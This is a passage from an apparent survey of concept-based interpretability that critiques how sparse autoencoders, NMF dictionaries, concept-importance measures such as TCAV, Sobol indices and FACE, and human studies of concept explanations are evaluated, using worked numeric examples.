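Another way to test an SAE is to check how well it would score without having learned meaningful features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used synthetic activations with 100 dimensions and 3,200 true atoms, about 20 of which were active at a time. When all atoms were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance.

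With more realistic, uneven frequencies, all four SAE variants explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the atoms, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most common atoms. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its atoms are wrong. TopK did best in this study but failed in Choi and colleagues' tests with 12,288 atoms, so it isn't necessarily the safest choice in general.

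Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs with 73,728 atoms on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept its atoms fixed at random values, and the second kept its encoder weights fixed. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, the atoms could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The editing test checks whether changing the coefficients can make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing, for example, the language people speak in Paris.

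| Measure | Normal SAE | Soft-frozen atoms | Fixed atoms | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts (BatchTopK) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The paper's claim that the baselines match normal SAEs rests mainly on the soft-frozen version, whose atoms are far from random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction allows an atom to turn by 37 degrees, so an atom that starts at right angles to a meaningful direction can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The versions with fully fixed parts did clearly worse on both measures in the table.

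The other two tests distinguish good atoms from bad ones less well. Soft-frozen features scored 0.88 on how well a written description predicted when they were active, and normal features scored 0.90. But this score depends only on which texts activate a feature, which depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen SAE had a trained encoder. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

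For probing, Korznikov and colleagues chose the one feature that best indicated a known property, such as whether a text was positive. In one comparison, the normal SAE and the one with fixed random atoms both had an accuracy of 0.70, and the one with a fixed encoder reached 0.65, where chance is 0.50. They point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with the property by chance, so finding one good feature for a known concept is weak evidence for the rest of the dictionary. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, which is a fair reading.

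In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights and found features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A later version of the study, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports similar interpretability scores for trained and random models "in many settings", across several sizes of Pythia and several ways of randomising the weights.

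Even an untrained language model's activations depend on the words it receives, so an SAE can find an easily described feature, such as one that responds to a particular word. CRAFT's colour concepts from an untrained ResNet50 probably arise in a similar way.

A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarises how Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers responded to the results. They considered the results valid but thought that the automatic procedure for describing and scoring features partly explained them. If so, a more demanding test might distinguish trained from untrained models. The commenter also found it unsurprising that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. A better description test wouldn't solve that problem, because it wouldn't show whether the model uses a feature. It therefore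 makes sense to train the same SAE on an untrained copy of the network and report both sets of scores.

### One small dictionary per class or one large one

A large dictionary is least useful when the concept is already known and labelled examples are available. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers based on SAE features had no consistent advantage over classifiers based on the original activations. Making the features more consistent doesn't seem to help much. In Choi and colleagues' probing tests, ConSDL was sometimes the best method and otherwise usually close to the best SAEs. Kim and colleagues' linear classifier is a simpler way to find out whether a layer represents stripes than searching thousands of features for one that responds to them.

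SAEs have a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to look for. Among 16,000 features of DINOv2, the archetypal SAE produced one for dogs' shadows, one for petal edges, and one that responded to barbers but not to their customers. An analyst would be unlikely to put these on a list of concepts to test. These examples are hand-picked, so we can't infer from them how many of the 16,000 features are equally clear.

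Instability is also less harmful in this kind of work, because each feature is treated only as a hypothesis. If an SAE finds a feature for barbers, one can test the hypothesis separately on new photographs of barbers and customers. But failing to find a feature isn't evidence that the network lacks it, since an SAE trained with another seed might have found it. Training several SAEs is therefore worthwhile, as is examining all their features, including those that only some of the SAEs find.

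To explain one class from a few hundred images, a small NMF is usually better than an SAE. A person can inspect all 25 concepts, and an SAE would have little data to learn from, as the small SAEs in Shafran and colleagues' experiments did. On DINOv2, relatives of NMF were more stable and SAEs were more accurate. But those dictionaries had 2,000 atoms and covered all of ImageNet, so the results don't show how an SAE would compare with 25 NMF concepts for a single class.

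A large shared dictionary is better suited to comparing classes, and it can preserve most of a network's accuracy. Qin and colleagues tested a published SAE for a version of CLIP. The model classified 68.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly with its original activations and 67.5% with the SAE's reconstructions in their place.

A shared dictionary can still be a poor fit for images unlike those used to train it. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfied his conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data, but increasingly violated them on datasets less similar to it. Someone applying an SAE trained on everyday photographs to medical scans should first check how well it reconstructs the scans, and may get better results by training a new one.

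## Measuring which concepts the model relies on

A concept can help to reconstruct the activations without affecting the prediction, like the grass behind the St Bernard. Ordinary factorisation uses only the activations, so it adds a pattern to the dictionary because the pattern recurs, whether or not the rest of the network uses it.

The wheel and grass example from the section on NMF shows how this can happen. The layer has three channels, and the concept vectors are (2, 1, 0) for the wheel and (0, 1, 3) for the grass. Suppose that a linear layer with the weights (1, −1, 2) computes the score for the class "lawnmower". The activation (4, 3, 3) then has a score of 4 − 3 + 6 = 7. Adding a fence with the concept vector (1, 1, 0) changes the score by 1 − 1 = 0, whatever the fence's coefficient. People might recognise the fence at once, and it might be needed to reconstruct the activation, but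 this score doesn't depend on it.

The same arithmetic explains why a good reconstruction can change the output. The reconstructions (5, 4, 3) and (4, 2, 4) are equally close to the original activation (4, 3, 3). The first still has a score of 7, because its error points in the fence's direction, but the second has a score of 10. For a small error, the change in the score is roughly the sum over channels of the error times the gradient. An error therefore matters most in the directions to which the classifier is most sensitive, and the squared error doesn't account for this sensitivity.

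Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, make this argument for classifiers in general. They took photographs that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced the network's activations with reconstructions from CRAFT's concepts. The network then classified only 40% of the "train" photographs correctly. For English springers, a breed of dog, the predicted class stayed the same but the probabilities shifted considerably.

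### Directional derivatives

Kim and colleagues measure importance by moving an activation slightly in a concept's direction and observing the class score. Their method is called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". For an image with activation a and a concept vector v of length 1, the directional derivative is:

S = lim (g(a + εv) − g(a)) / ε = ∇g(a) · v, as ε goes to 0

Here g outputs the score of one class before it is converted to a probability. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. A TCAV score of 0.8 for "striped" and "zebra" means that moving the activations slightly in the striped direction would raise the zebra score for 80% of zebra images. A meaningless direction should be about as likely to raise the class score as to lower it, so Kim and colleagues use a t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score across their repeated training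 runs differs from 0.5.

The TCAV score uses only the sign of the derivative S, so a concept that raises the class score by a negligible amount in every image gets the maximum score of 1, the same as a concept that raises it a lot. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the derivative's size, and Zhang and colleagues do this in ICE by averaging the derivatives.

The derivative also doesn't depend on how much of the concept the image contains. The derivative for stripes can be large even in a photograph without stripes, where they can't have contributed to the prediction. TCAV is therefore better suited to measuring what a classifier is sensitive to than to explaining a particular score.

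### Exact weights before a linear layer

Derivatives are simplest at the last convolutional layer of a network such as ResNet50, where only averaging over positions and a linear layer follow. Zhang and colleagues write the activations as the reconstruction plus a residual R, which gives:

score = ūVᵀw + r̄w + b

Here w holds the class weights, b is a constant, and ū and r̄ are the coefficients and the residual averaged over positions. The exact weight of a concept is the dot product of its vector and w. With w = (1, −1, 2), the wheel has a weight of 2 − 1 = 1 and the grass has a weight of −1 + 6 = 5. The activation (4, 3, 3) has coefficients of 2 for wheel and 1 for grass, so the wheel contributes 2 × 1 = 2 and the grass contributes 1 × 5 = 5. If b is 0, these add up to the score of 7. The grass contributes more even though its coefficient is smaller.

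Contributions are easier to compare than weights, because they don't depend on the arbitrary scale of the concept vectors.

At this layer, the TCAV score is almost useless for ranking concepts. The derivative is the same in every image, so any concept with a nonzero weight scores either 0 or 1, and the wheel and the grass both score 1.

The residual term is the part of the score that the concepts don't explain. For the activation (4, 1, 0), the closest non-negative reconstruction was 1.8 wheels and no grass. The true score is 3, of which wheels contribute 1.8 and the residual, (0.4, −0.8, 0), contributes 1.2. The concepts leave 40% of the score unexplained, even though the squared error is less than 5% of the activation's squared length.

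### Total Sobol indices

When more layers with ReLUs follow, no single weight exactly measures a concept's importance. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues argue that derivatives become noisier the further the layer is from the output, which fits the measurements by Mikriukov and colleagues described earlier. Fel and colleagues instead use total Sobol indices from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect a model's output.

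The method multiplies each coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1, reconstructs the activation and computes the output Y. After many repetitions, it attributes the variance of Y to the concepts:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance in Y when only Mᵢ, the multiplier for concept i, changes, averaged over many choices of the other multipliers. To estimate it, one can draw two sets of multipliers, replace Mᵢ in the first set with its value from the second, and record half the squared change in Y. Averaging this quantity over many such draws gives the estimate.

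In our example, Y = 2M₁ + 5M₂. The variance is proportional to 2² + 5² = 29, so the indices are 4/29 for wheel and 25/29 for grass.

| Measure for the activation (4, 3, 3) | Wheel | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2 | 1 |
| TCAV score | 1 | 1 |
| Exact weight | 1 | 5 |
| Contribution to the score | 2 | 5 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Squaring exaggerates the difference between the concepts and removes the sign. If the grass lowered the score by 5, its index would still be 0.86. Finding out whether an important concept counts for or against the class therefore requires another measure.

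The advantage of Sobol indices is clearer when concepts interact. On the lawn, the coefficients are 2 for wheel and 5 for grass, so both derivatives of the earlier neuron, ReLU(wheel − grass), are 0. But the random multipliers sometimes reduce the grass coefficient enough to make the output positive, so the Sobol indices are 0.46 for wheel and 0.88 for grass. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the two concepts.

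The multipliers can only weaken a concept, so a concept with a coefficient of 0 also has an index of 0. If a classifier rejects "lawnmower" because it detects no grass, the index for grass won't show this, but a derivative might.

### Deleting and inserting concepts

Researchers compare importance measures by testing whether the highest-ranked concepts have the largest effect on the model's output. A deletion test sets the concepts' coefficients to zero one at a time, from the highest-ranked concept down, and records the output after each step. An insertion test starts with all coefficients at zero and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls quickly and the insertion curve rises quickly. The area under each curve summarises the result in one number.

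Deleting the grass first lowers the score from 7 to 2 and then to 0, while deleting the wheel first lowers it from 7 to 5 and then to 0. Ranking the grass first is therefore better. The insertion test gives the same result, since restoring the grass first brings the score to 5 instead of 2.

In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues ran both tests on more than 100,000 images, ranking the same concepts by Sobol indices and by TCAV scores. The Sobol rankings produced steeper curves, as they also did for concepts from PCA and two other factorisation methods. This is good evidence that Sobol indices rank concepts better than TCAV scores do, but weaker evidence that doing so requires random perturbations. TCAV ignores both the coefficients and the size of the derivative, so a simple measure that includes them might have done just as well.

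### The best ranking at the penultimate layer

In their later framework, Fel and colleagues show that several simple measures can't be beaten when only a linear layer follows. Their two theorems cover four ways of measuring importance:

- Gradient × input multiplies the derivative by the coefficient.
- Integrated gradients average the derivative while all the coefficients grow from zero to their actual values, then multiply it by the coefficient.
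- Occlusion removes one concept and measures how much the score drops.
- RISE applies random multipliers to the other concepts and averages the output while the concept itself stays intact.

At the penultimate layer, the first three are proportional to the concept's contribution, which is 2 for the wheel and 5 for the grass in our example. RISE gives 4.5 and 6, which preserves the order. Because the score is a sum of contributions, removing the concepts with the largest contributions lowers the score most, however many are removed. Ranking concepts by contribution is therefore optimal at every step of the deletion test, and the same reasoning applies to insertion.

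The second theorem concerns μFidelity, a test that removes random, equal-sized groups of concepts and correlates the drop in the score with the summed importance of the removed concepts. All four measures achieve a correlation of 1.

The proofs don't cover Sobol indices, which CRAFT uses to rank concepts. Sobol indices would give the same order as the methods the proofs do cover, as long as every contribution is positive. But a concept that strongly lowers the score also gets a high index, and deleting it early would raise the score. At the layer where the proofs apply, a single multiplication can therefore give a better ranking than CRAFT's.

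The proofs assume that the score is linear in the coefficients, so they don't apply to earlier layers or to the probabilities. Fel and colleagues found that, averaged across eight importance measures, results on all three tests improved towards the output of a ResNet50. In earlier layers, occlusion can fail completely. If a later neuron responds fully to either a wheel or a window and both are present, removing just one has no effect, so occlusion rates both as unimportant.

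The theorems also take the dictionary as given, so they guarantee the best ranking of whatever concepts it contains, including meaningless ones. The tests use the score of the reconstruction, so a perfect result doesn't rule out a large residual.

### From one image to the whole class

A concept that matters for most images of a class may be irrelevant to a particular mistake. Fel and colleagues therefore compute importance separately for each image, using integrated gradients with NMF at the penultimate layer. They then summarise each concept by its prevalence, which depends on how often it is the most important concept in an image, and its reliability, which is the classifier's accuracy on the images where it is most important.

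For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. A concept that looked like a pile of round, yellow objects was much less reliable, with an accuracy of 40%. The concepts also helped explain some errors. The network had classified an orange as a lemon because of the texture of its peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape.

Low reliability doesn't show that a concept causes errors. Piles of yellow fruit may be harder to classify, whichever concept the network uses. One could test whether the concept causes the errors by removing it from the misclassified images and checking whether the predictions improve.

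### Including the predictions in the factorisation

All of these measures are applied after the factorisation, when it may already have lost something the classifier needs. Bhusal and colleagues' method, FACE (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction), instead includes the predictions in the objective of NMF:

minimise ½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q) subject to U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0

The classifier outputs class probabilities p for the original activations and q for the reconstructions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p · log(p/q) over the classes. It is 0 if p and q are identical and grows as they diverge. The parameter λ sets the weight of the KL term relative to the reconstruction error. Because the KL term depends on the classifier, the usual NMF algorithms no longer work. FACE instead uses gradient descent and sets any negative entries to zero after each step.

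A known inequality limits the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities to at most √(2 · KL), so a small divergence guarantees that the probabilities are close. The guarantee is fairly loose at the values FACE achieves. A divergence of 0.22 still allows up to 33 percentage points of probability to move to other classes.

Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on two classifiers, using 25 concepts per class. The images came from ImageNet, COCO (everyday scenes) and CelebA (celebrity portraits, which they sorted into four classes, such as "gray hair" and "wearing hat"). The table shows the results for ResNet-34. The deletion score here measures how much accuracy the classifier loses as concepts are removed, so higher is better.

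| Dataset and measure | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: KL divergence | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet: deletion score | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| COCO: KL divergence | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| COCO: deletion score | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| CelebA: KL divergence | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| CelebA: deletion score | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |

FACE was best on both measures in all three datasets, and on insertion too. Its reconstructions also preserved every correct prediction in the test where CRAFT kept only 40% for "train". However, its reconstruction error was larger than ICE's in every comparison.

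The new term probably does not explain all of these gains, however. When Bhusal and colleagues varied λ on ImageNet, the divergence was 0.302 at every value tested from 10⁻²⁵, which practically removes the term, to 10⁻⁵, the value they favour for that dataset. Increasing λ to 0.1 raised the divergence to 0.420, although a stronger penalty should lower it. But replacing the KL term with two other measures of disagreement raised the divergence from 0.220 to 0.279 and 0.315, which is hard to explain if the term has no effect. The clearest support for the term comes from CelebA, where they used a much larger λ and the divergence fell to a fifth of CRAFT's, although the deletion score hardly improved.

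The starting values had a much larger effect. For the class "golf", FACE's deletion score was 0.39 with random starting values and 0.92 with values from a singular value decomposition. This difference is larger than any gap between FACE and CRAFT in the table. A fair test of the KL term would be to run the same algorithm with the same starting values and λ = 0.

The high deletion scores may also arise because a single concept carries nearly the whole prediction. With 25 concepts, the highest possible score is 0.96, which requires accuracy to fall to zero as soon as the first concept is removed. Bhusal and colleagues also measured how unevenly importance was distributed, on a scale that reaches 0.96 when one concept has all of it. FACE scored between 0.895 and 0.949. They count this as an advantage because an explanation with few important concepts is simpler. But a single dominant concept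 might just represent "typical golf picture", which would explain little.

Nobody has tested whether people understand FACE's concepts better or worse than ordinary NMF concepts. For "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept showed hair and FACE's showed facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on the face. One could check this by changing only the hair colour in the photographs and seeing whether the prediction changes.

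### Subspaces and completeness

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff's Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), from 2023, defines each concept as a subspace, which is a set of directions together with all their combinations. Fel and colleagues describe this as a departure from the usual one-dimensional approach.

Representing a concept as a subspace helps when the concept takes several forms. Suppose wheels seen from the side produce multiples of (2, 1, 0) and wheels seen from the front produce multiples of (1, 2, 0). No single direction fits both, but the plane formed by the first two channels contains them and all their mixtures. However, the subspace doesn't have a single weight. With the class weights (1, −1, 2), a wheel from the side raises the lawnmower score by 1, while a wheel from the front lowers it by 1. The concept's importance therefore has to be measured for each image or averaged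 over many.

MCD splits an activation into one part for each concept subspace and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. If a linear layer follows, the score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts and the remainder, plus the constant b. Completeness depends on the remainder's contribution, which is the part of the score that the concepts don't explain, much like the residual in ICE.

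If the wheel plane is the only concept, the activation (4, 3, 3) splits into (4, 3, 0), which lies in the plane, and a remainder of (0, 0, 3). The part in the plane has 74% of the activation's squared length but contributes only 1 of the 7 points in the score. The concept therefore explains little of this prediction, even though it reconstructs most of the activation.

Adding dimensions can always reduce the remainder, just as a larger k reduces the error in NMF. A completeness figure is therefore informative only when reported with the number of dimensions used, and it should be measured on new images. Positive and negative remainders can also cancel when averaged over a class, so it is better to average their absolute values.

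## Showing concepts to people and testing whether they understand them

A concept can account for most of a class score without anyone knowing what the concept is. In a ResNet50, a concept vector is a list of 2,048 numbers that people can't interpret directly, so researchers translate it into pictures or words. Each translation leaves out most of the data behind the concept, so people who find it convincing may have understood only the examples they saw.

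### The highest-scoring examples

The simplest display sorts the crops by their coefficient for a concept and shows the first few, as CRAFT does. ICE instead ranks whole photographs by their average coefficient over all positions of the feature map. This favours photographs in which the concept covers a large area, so a large faint patch can outrank a small distinct one. For example, a coefficient of 1 at 20 of 49 positions averages 0.41, while a coefficient of 9 at one position averages 0.18.

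Both displays omit the examples with middling scores, which usually far outnumber those shown. In the earlier comparison of factorisation methods, 44% of the NMF coefficients for ResNet50 were zero, so the average concept was active in 56% of the activations. At that rate, a concept would be active in 560 of 1,000 crops, and a row of ten would show fewer than 2% of them.

Suppose the ten crops with the highest coefficients all show snow, but crops with half their coefficient show white walls, paper and polar bears. Someone who sees only those ten will call the concept "snow", although "large pale surface" would be more accurate. Crops with middling coefficients can also contribute more to the classifier's output in total. If 100 crops have a coefficient of 5 and another 500 have a coefficient of 2, the weaker group accounts for two thirds of the concept's total contribution to a linear class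 score. Drawing a few crops at random from each part of the range, including some with a coefficient of zero, would reveal such cases with little effort.

### Heatmaps and concept attribution maps

A viewer can't tell from a photograph of a dog on a lawn whether the concept is the ear or the grass, so ICE also marks a region. It rescales the concept's coefficients at the 49 positions so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then highlights only the area above 0.5.

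If coefficients are rescaled separately for each photograph, the strongest position always gets a value of 1, however weak the concept is. Coefficients between 0 and 10 in one photograph and between 0 and 0.4 in another can then produce identical highlights. The threshold also removes weaker instances. If one dog's ear has a coefficient of 10 and a second dog's ear in the same photograph has 4.9, only the first stays visible.

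CRAFT's coefficients don't indicate where in a crop a concept is, so Fel and colleagues locate it with concept attribution maps, which show how strongly each part of the image affects the concept's coefficient. One way to make a map is to cover one part of the image at a time, recompute the activation, solve for the coefficients again with V fixed, and measure how far the concept's coefficient falls.

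The other way uses gradients. The chain rule splits the effect of a pixel on a coefficient into the effect of the pixel on the activation and the effect of the activation on the coefficient. Ordinary backpropagation gives the first part, but the second is harder because the coefficients solve a non-negative least-squares problem and have no single formula. Fel and colleagues therefore differentiate the conditions that every solution must satisfy, a technique called implicit differentiation. After a small change in the activation, coefficients that the constraint holds at zero stay at zero, while the positive ones change as in ordinary least squares.

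The vectors (2, 1, 0) for wheel and (0, 1, 3) for grass show the difference this makes. When both concepts are present, small changes d₁, d₂ and d₃ in the three channels change the wheel coefficient by 0.41d₁ + 0.18d₂ − 0.06d₃. For the activation (4, 1, 0), whose grass coefficient is zero, the wheel coefficient changes by 0.4d₁ + 0.2d₂. The grass coefficient stays at zero, so the grass map is blank, as it should be. A pseudo-inverse, the standard shortcut for such equations, ignores the non-negativity constraint and would still mark pixels for grass.

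These maps show where a concept is, but not which property of the marked pixels matters, such as their colour or texture. They also have the same weaknesses as the heatmap methods used to make them. Fel and colleagues warn that a heatmap can look convincing and still be wrong.

### Synthetic images

Researchers can also generate an image that activates a concept vector v as strongly as possible. Starting from an arbitrary image x, they adjust the pixels step by step to maximise:

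(h(x) · v) × cos(h(x), v) − R(x)

Here h(x) is the activation, cos is the cosine similarity, and R is a penalty on unnatural images. The dot product alone would favour any image with a large activation. For the wheel vector, the dot product is 11 for the mixed activation (4, 3, 3) and 10 for the pure wheel (4, 2, 0). Multiplying by the cosine changes these to 9.3 and 10, so the pure wheel scores higher.

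A synthetic image can isolate a pattern that always appears with other things in photographs. But it shows an extreme case the network would never encounter in practice, and its appearance depends partly on the penalty used to generate it. A single image can also hide the fact that a concept takes several forms, such as wheels seen from the side and from the front. Fel and colleagues judged that the synthetic images for chainsaws, English springers and golf balls reflected the concepts, but they placed these images next to the matching crops. A viewer who has just seen crops of a chainsaw blade will find a blade in the synthetic image more easily.

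### Automatic labels

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that people can't always name a CRAFT concept and may see what they expect to see in the crops. They suggest having a captioning model describe the crops. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) did something similar for text in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*. They gave GPT-4o the ten texts that most activated each concept, with a value for every token, and told it to summarise the concept in at most ten words or answer that it found no relation.

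Labels are the only practical option for a dictionary with thousands of features, but they also hide the most. A reader who sees only the word "snow" can't notice that one of the ten examples was a bedsheet. A label written from the top examples, like the examples themselves, doesn't show what gets middling scores. The option to answer "no relation" keeps the model from having to describe incoherent concepts.

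### What the tests measure

Researchers test these displays with several tasks, which require different kinds of understanding:

| Test | Task | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Decide which of several concepts a new image shows | Telling the concepts apart |
| Free naming | Describe a concept in a word or two | Seeing the same thing in it as other people |
| Intruder test | Find the example that belongs to another concept | Noticing what the remaining examples share |
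| Prediction | Say what the model will output for an input | Knowing how the model uses its concepts |

People can pass the first three tests without learning anything about the model's decisions. An intruder test also gets easier when the intruder is very different from the other examples, so 80% success rates from two studies may not be comparable. The intruder test does work for concepts that have no name, which naming tests penalise.

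Asking people to predict a model's output is the test closest to the purpose of an explanation, but people can often predict a classifier's answer without understanding the classifier. If it recognises 95% of dogs correctly, someone who predicts "dog" for every picture of a dog will be right about 95% of the time on those pictures. The test therefore needs a comparison group that receives no explanation.

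### ICE's study of matching and naming

Zhang and colleagues recruited 157 people online to compare concepts from NMF, k-means and PCA in two ImageNet classifiers and one bird classifier. They assigned each person to one method and one classifier, making nine groups of about 17 people. For each class, they extracted ten concepts and kept the five with the highest weights. Participants saw a new image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from the five, each illustrated by five prototype images. After five practice images, they answered 15 questions, each with a 20% chance of a correct guess.

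| Classifier | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA with all three classifiers (p < 0.001), but it beat k-means significantly only on Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). On ResNet50 with ImageNet, the 8-point difference between NMF and k-means was inconclusive (p = 0.159), because the groups were so small and the results so varied that the true difference could plausibly be anything from zero to about 16 points. There was no sign of a difference on the bird classifier (p = 1.00). K-means also wasn't reliably better than PCA, since the two were about equal on Inception-V3. Zhang and colleagues treat k-means as a stand-in for ACE, but they applied it to positions in the feature map, so the study didn't test ACE's segments.

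The researchers excluded everyone who scored below 20%, which raises the averages. About 40% of people who guessed every answer would fall below this limit, and the rest would average 27%. The exclusion probably raised PCA's average most, because its concepts were the hardest to match and people would have guessed most often on them. The real gap between NMF and PCA may therefore be larger than the table shows.

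A more serious limitation is that Zhang and colleagues took test images only from the 10% that activated the target concept most strongly, so that the concept would be visible. This is a reasonable way to test whether people can recognise a concept at all. But the prototypes also activated the concept strongly, so we can't tell from the study whether people would recognise it in an ordinary image.

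Participants also described each concept in one or two words. The researchers compared these descriptions using GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, the average similarity was 0.59 for NMF, 0.56 for k-means and 0.52 for PCA, but these differences weren't significant. Differences were significant only for birds, where NMF and k-means both scored 0.70 and PCA scored 0.59.

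Naming may have separated the methods less clearly because two people who disagree about a concept can still get a high score. For example, "ear" and "nose" have fairly similar word vectors. The study also didn't include meaningless concepts, which would have shown how low the score can go.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, the PCA group reported 78.3% confidence and the NMF group 77.7%, although the PCA group was right only half as often. On Inception-V3, the NMF group was the most accurate and the least confident, though the differences in confidence weren't significant. The PCA group was clearly less confident than the NMF group only with the bird classifier. PCA could easily have scored as high as NMF in a study that only asked people whether an explanation made sense.

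### Naming from a fixed list

Zhang and colleagues let people write their own descriptions because someone who is unsure might choose the closest word from a fixed list, making the concept look clearer than it is. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, used a fixed vocabulary but included the answer "None of them". For comparison, they also showed participants regions they had annotated by hand and regions they had scribbled at random.

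The concepts came from a network that learns them together with the classification task, so the results don't measure how clear NMF concepts are. On bird photographs, participants found a suitable phrase in 87% of their answers for the learned concepts, 95% for the annotated regions and 21% for the random ones. Any two participants chose exactly the same phrase 53% of the time for a learned concept, 60% for an annotated region and 20% for a random one.

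The random regions are the most useful part of this design. People found some shared meaning in about a fifth of these cases, although none was intended, so this rate is a better baseline than zero. The annotated regions provide a realistic upper limit, since people often used different words even for those.

### Predicting the classifier's answer

In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues tested whether concepts help people predict a classifier's answers, following a 2021 design by Colin, Fel and colleagues. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for seven new images without any explanation. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained on the same images without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

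The classifiers distinguished huskies from wolves, classified leaves that only specialists can identify, and distinguished red foxes from kit foxes. Between 22 and 32 people tested each concept method in each task.

| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method for each task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
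| CRAFT with concept attribution maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

In the test with huskies and wolves, people who had trained with CRAFT predicted 94% of the classifier's answers correctly, compared with 62% for those without explanations. Most of the benefit came from the concepts, and the attribution maps added to it.

CRAFT's score of 1.15 for leaves corresponds to 86% correct answers, and the best heatmap's 1.13 corresponds to 85%. With 672 answers from 32 people, random variation alone could easily produce this difference. Concepts seem to have helped compared with no explanation, but there's no good evidence that they helped more than a heatmap. The baseline also seems to come from the 2021 study, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

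### Why concepts did not help with the foxes

A score of 0.87 means that CRAFT users predicted 52% of the answers correctly, compared with 60% for people without explanations. Guessing between the two kinds of fox would give about 50%. With more training, the CRAFT group's accuracy fell from 56.5% in the first session to 49.4% in the third. Fel and colleagues say only that no method beats the baseline on this task and that it needs more work.

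One likely reason is that the fox classifier does not follow a simple rule. The husky and wolf pictures come from the study that introduced LIME, where the classifier relied on snow in the background. A concept display can show such a rule with one row of image crops. Fel and colleagues describe the fox task as a test of complex failure cases, and five images per session may be too few for participants to learn several interacting rules.

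The two fox species also share most of their parts. If the classifier detects ears, fur and a muzzle in both, its answer may depend on how strong each concept is. The top crops for "ear" show what the concept looks like, but not that a coefficient of 3 favours one species and a coefficient of 5 the other. Hiding the middling scores would make the classifier harder to understand here too.

Neither reason fully explains why CRAFT users did worse than people without explanations. The CRAFT users may have given up a partly correct hunch, such as their own impression of the species, for a rule that fitted the five training images but not the new ones. None of the heatmaps helped either, so the problem isn't specific to concepts. Adding attribution maps to the concepts made no difference, so not knowing where the concepts were in the image probably wasn't the only problem.

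One could test these explanations by fitting a small decision tree that predicts the classifier's answers from the concept coefficients. If the tree predicted them accurately, the concepts would contain the necessary information and the problem would be how they were displayed. If not, no display of those concepts could have helped much.

### Tests with concepts from text

Sun and colleagues compared four ways of finding concepts in text classifiers. These included COCKATIEL, which applies NMF to the last layer, and their own ECO-Concept, which learns the concepts together with the classification task and uses a language model's judgement to make them clearer.

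In an intruder test with four texts per question, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time, participants averaged 73% correct with COCKATIEL and 81% with ECO-Concept across seven datasets. The other two methods averaged 59% and 57%. Each dataset's result seems to rest on only 60 answers per method, so many of the differences on individual datasets could be due to chance, but ECO-Concept came first on all seven. COCKATIEL uses NMF, so its score indicates that NMF concepts can be fairly coherent in text as well as in images.

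In a separate experiment, 24 people first classified 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles without help, then predicted the model's answers with the aid of an explanation. COCKATIEL raised accuracy from 81% to 97% on beer reviews and from 71% to 83% on news. ECO-Concept reached 98% and 87%.

This task is much easier than the one in CRAFT. The explanations stayed visible and included each concept's contribution to each class, so participants could often find the answer by checking which class had the larger contributions. Their success shows that people can read the explanations correctly, but not that they learned something about the model they could apply to a new text. Everyone also saw the texts without explanations first, so part of the gain may come from seeing them a second time.

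With COCKATIEL, people predicted the answers for beer reviews much more accurately than without an explanation, but their average confidence fell from 4.52 to 4.13. Confidence was also misleading in ICE's study, but in the opposite direction.

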